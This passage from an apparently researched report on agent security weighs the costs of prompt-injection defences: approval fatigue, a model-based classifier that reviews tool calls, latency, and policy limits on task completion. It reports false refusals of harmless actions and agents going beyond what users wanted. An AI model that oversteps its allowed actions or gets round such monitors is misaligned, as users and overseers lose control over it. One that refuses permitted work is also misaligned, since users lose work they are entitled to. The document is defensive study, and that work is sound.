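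Open-ended requests explain only part of the losses. Ma and colleagues found that users fully specify what they want in 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, leave some details to outside content in 30, and leave the choice of action open in 12. GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks undefended and four with Progent, so with Progent it must have failed at least 14 of the 18 fully specified tasks.

The assistants often stopped to ask the user for confirmation at an unexpected step, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. The results therefore describe assistants working alone. The instruction made false refusals more damaging, because in some of these cases the assistants could have asked the user instead of refusing.

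### How carefully people review requests

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users for approval while the agent was running, and none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. A single programming request can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file change or command.

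People soon stop reading approval prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding assistant. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

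Behavior outside the experiment supports the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, and suggests that the approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

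*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

Prudentia's security results assume that the user never approves an attack. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing 52 questions to seven should help people concentrate, but it won't make them reliable reviewers.

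### Designs that ask less often

A developer can have the assistant ask users to approve larger units of work, such as whole plans, instead of individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but rejecting it suggests that they read it. The wording of a request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews earlier research on security warnings, which found that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without really evaluating them, and that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

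Users can also write rules in advance, but in one experiment this weakened protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants with such rules saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions. The participants themselves had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. Many of their rules only required the agent to ask, which left the decision for later.

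Another option is to let a model do the reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, which works as follows:

1. The harness allows tools that only read data, and edits to files inside the project, without any review.
2. For other actions, a classifier gives a quick yes or no and blocks anything doubtful. It sees the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but neither the tool results nor the assistant's own explanations, so a command hidden in a web page can't address it directly.
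3. If the quick check objects, the classifier examines the action again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. The harness returns a refusal to the assistant, which can look for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the assistant and asks the user.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4 percent but let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the assistant had gone further than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

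Even 0.4 percent adds up. If errors are independent, an assistant that takes 200 reviewed actions has a

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

chance of at least one false refusal. This is tolerable only because the assistant can usually find another way. If each refusal ended the run, more than half of such long tasks would fail.

A later version of the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. Anthropic made this system the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The approach also takes decisions away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only two choices, constant prompts or a model reviewer that users have little or no control over.

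### Delay and computing

Whether a defence slows the assistant noticeably depends mostly on whether it needs another model call.

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed checks and a hash-chained record, each time the harness moves data | 0.01 to 0.08 milliseconds |
| Logging one tool call in the Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 milliseconds |
| Aegis's scan of a tool call | 8.3 milliseconds |
| One extra model call | 1 to 30 seconds |

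The first row comes from 20,000 trials by Shah and Kathrotia. Condensing a conversation took the longest because the harness had to compare the identifiers in the text before and after. A one-second model call still takes about 12,000 times as long. Some checks require such a call, such as checking whether a paraphrased summary has kept the user's rule.

FIDES's checks are fast, but querying the quarantined model adds model calls. Prudentia adds planning steps. Kolluri and colleagues counted turns but did not record times. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, the basic planner with checks took an average of 4.5 turns, FIDES 7.7 and Prudentia 9.1. At 1 to 30 seconds per call, Prudentia's extra turns would add about five seconds to more than two minutes compared with the basic planner.

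Prudentia also processed much more text. With GPT-4o, its average cost per task was 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the suite, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic planner with checks. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost, and they expect that further training could replace many of the long instructions in its prompt. A few cents may matter less to an office worker than avoiding one interruption, but the cost might matter more to a company running millions of small tasks.

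### Will better models remove the cost?

Costa and colleagues repeated their tests with o1, an early reasoning model. Their results help show whether these losses will disappear as models improve, because they can be used to separate the model's mistakes from the effect of the rules. The table averages the results over the four suites.

| Model | Basic, no checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
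|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Working through variables lowered GPT-4o's score by about 24 percentage points but lowered the score of o1, the better model, by only about 6. The checks themselves lowered GPT-4o's score by about 11 points and o1's by about 17, probably because o1 made fewer mistakes along the way and so reached the forbidden action more often.

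The limit can be stated exactly. Let *S*(*d*) again be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data are in state *d*, and let *A* be the set of sequences the policy allows. An assistant can complete the task without approval only if

*S*(*d*) ∩ *A* ≠ ∅.

A better model is more likely to find a sequence that belongs to both sets. If there is none, no model can find one.

FIDES with o1 was already close to this limit in two suites. About 56 percent of the banking tasks and 57 percent of the Slack tasks are data-independent, and it completed 56 and 54 percent of all tasks in those suites. The figures don't match exactly because a few data-dependent tasks can succeed within the rules and some data-independent tasks still failed. In the workspace and travel suites, at least 90 percent of the tasks are data-independent, but FIDES with o1 completed only 65 and 68 percent, so better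 models could complete many more. Prudentia's results with GPT-5 confirm that models can narrow such gaps when they know the rules.

A stronger assistant does not help much when a separate component makes the mistakes. In AgentDyn, the task completion rate without a defence was 12 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With PIGuard, the gain was less than two points because the classifier still removed the same helpful instructions. With DRIFT, the newer Claude model completed fewer tasks than the older one, and GPT-5.1 completed only one task in 60. Neither AgentDyn nor the Prudentia study included the leading models of late 2026, which may use these designs better.

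Better models could also make strict designs less necessary. On AgentDyn, Progent lowered the fixed attack's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, but utility fell from 72 to 17 percent. Few users would accept that trade-off for reading newsletters. Payments are different because one success may be enough for the attacker. When Li and colleagues adapted their attack to the scenarios, it worked 3 percent of the time against the same undefended model.
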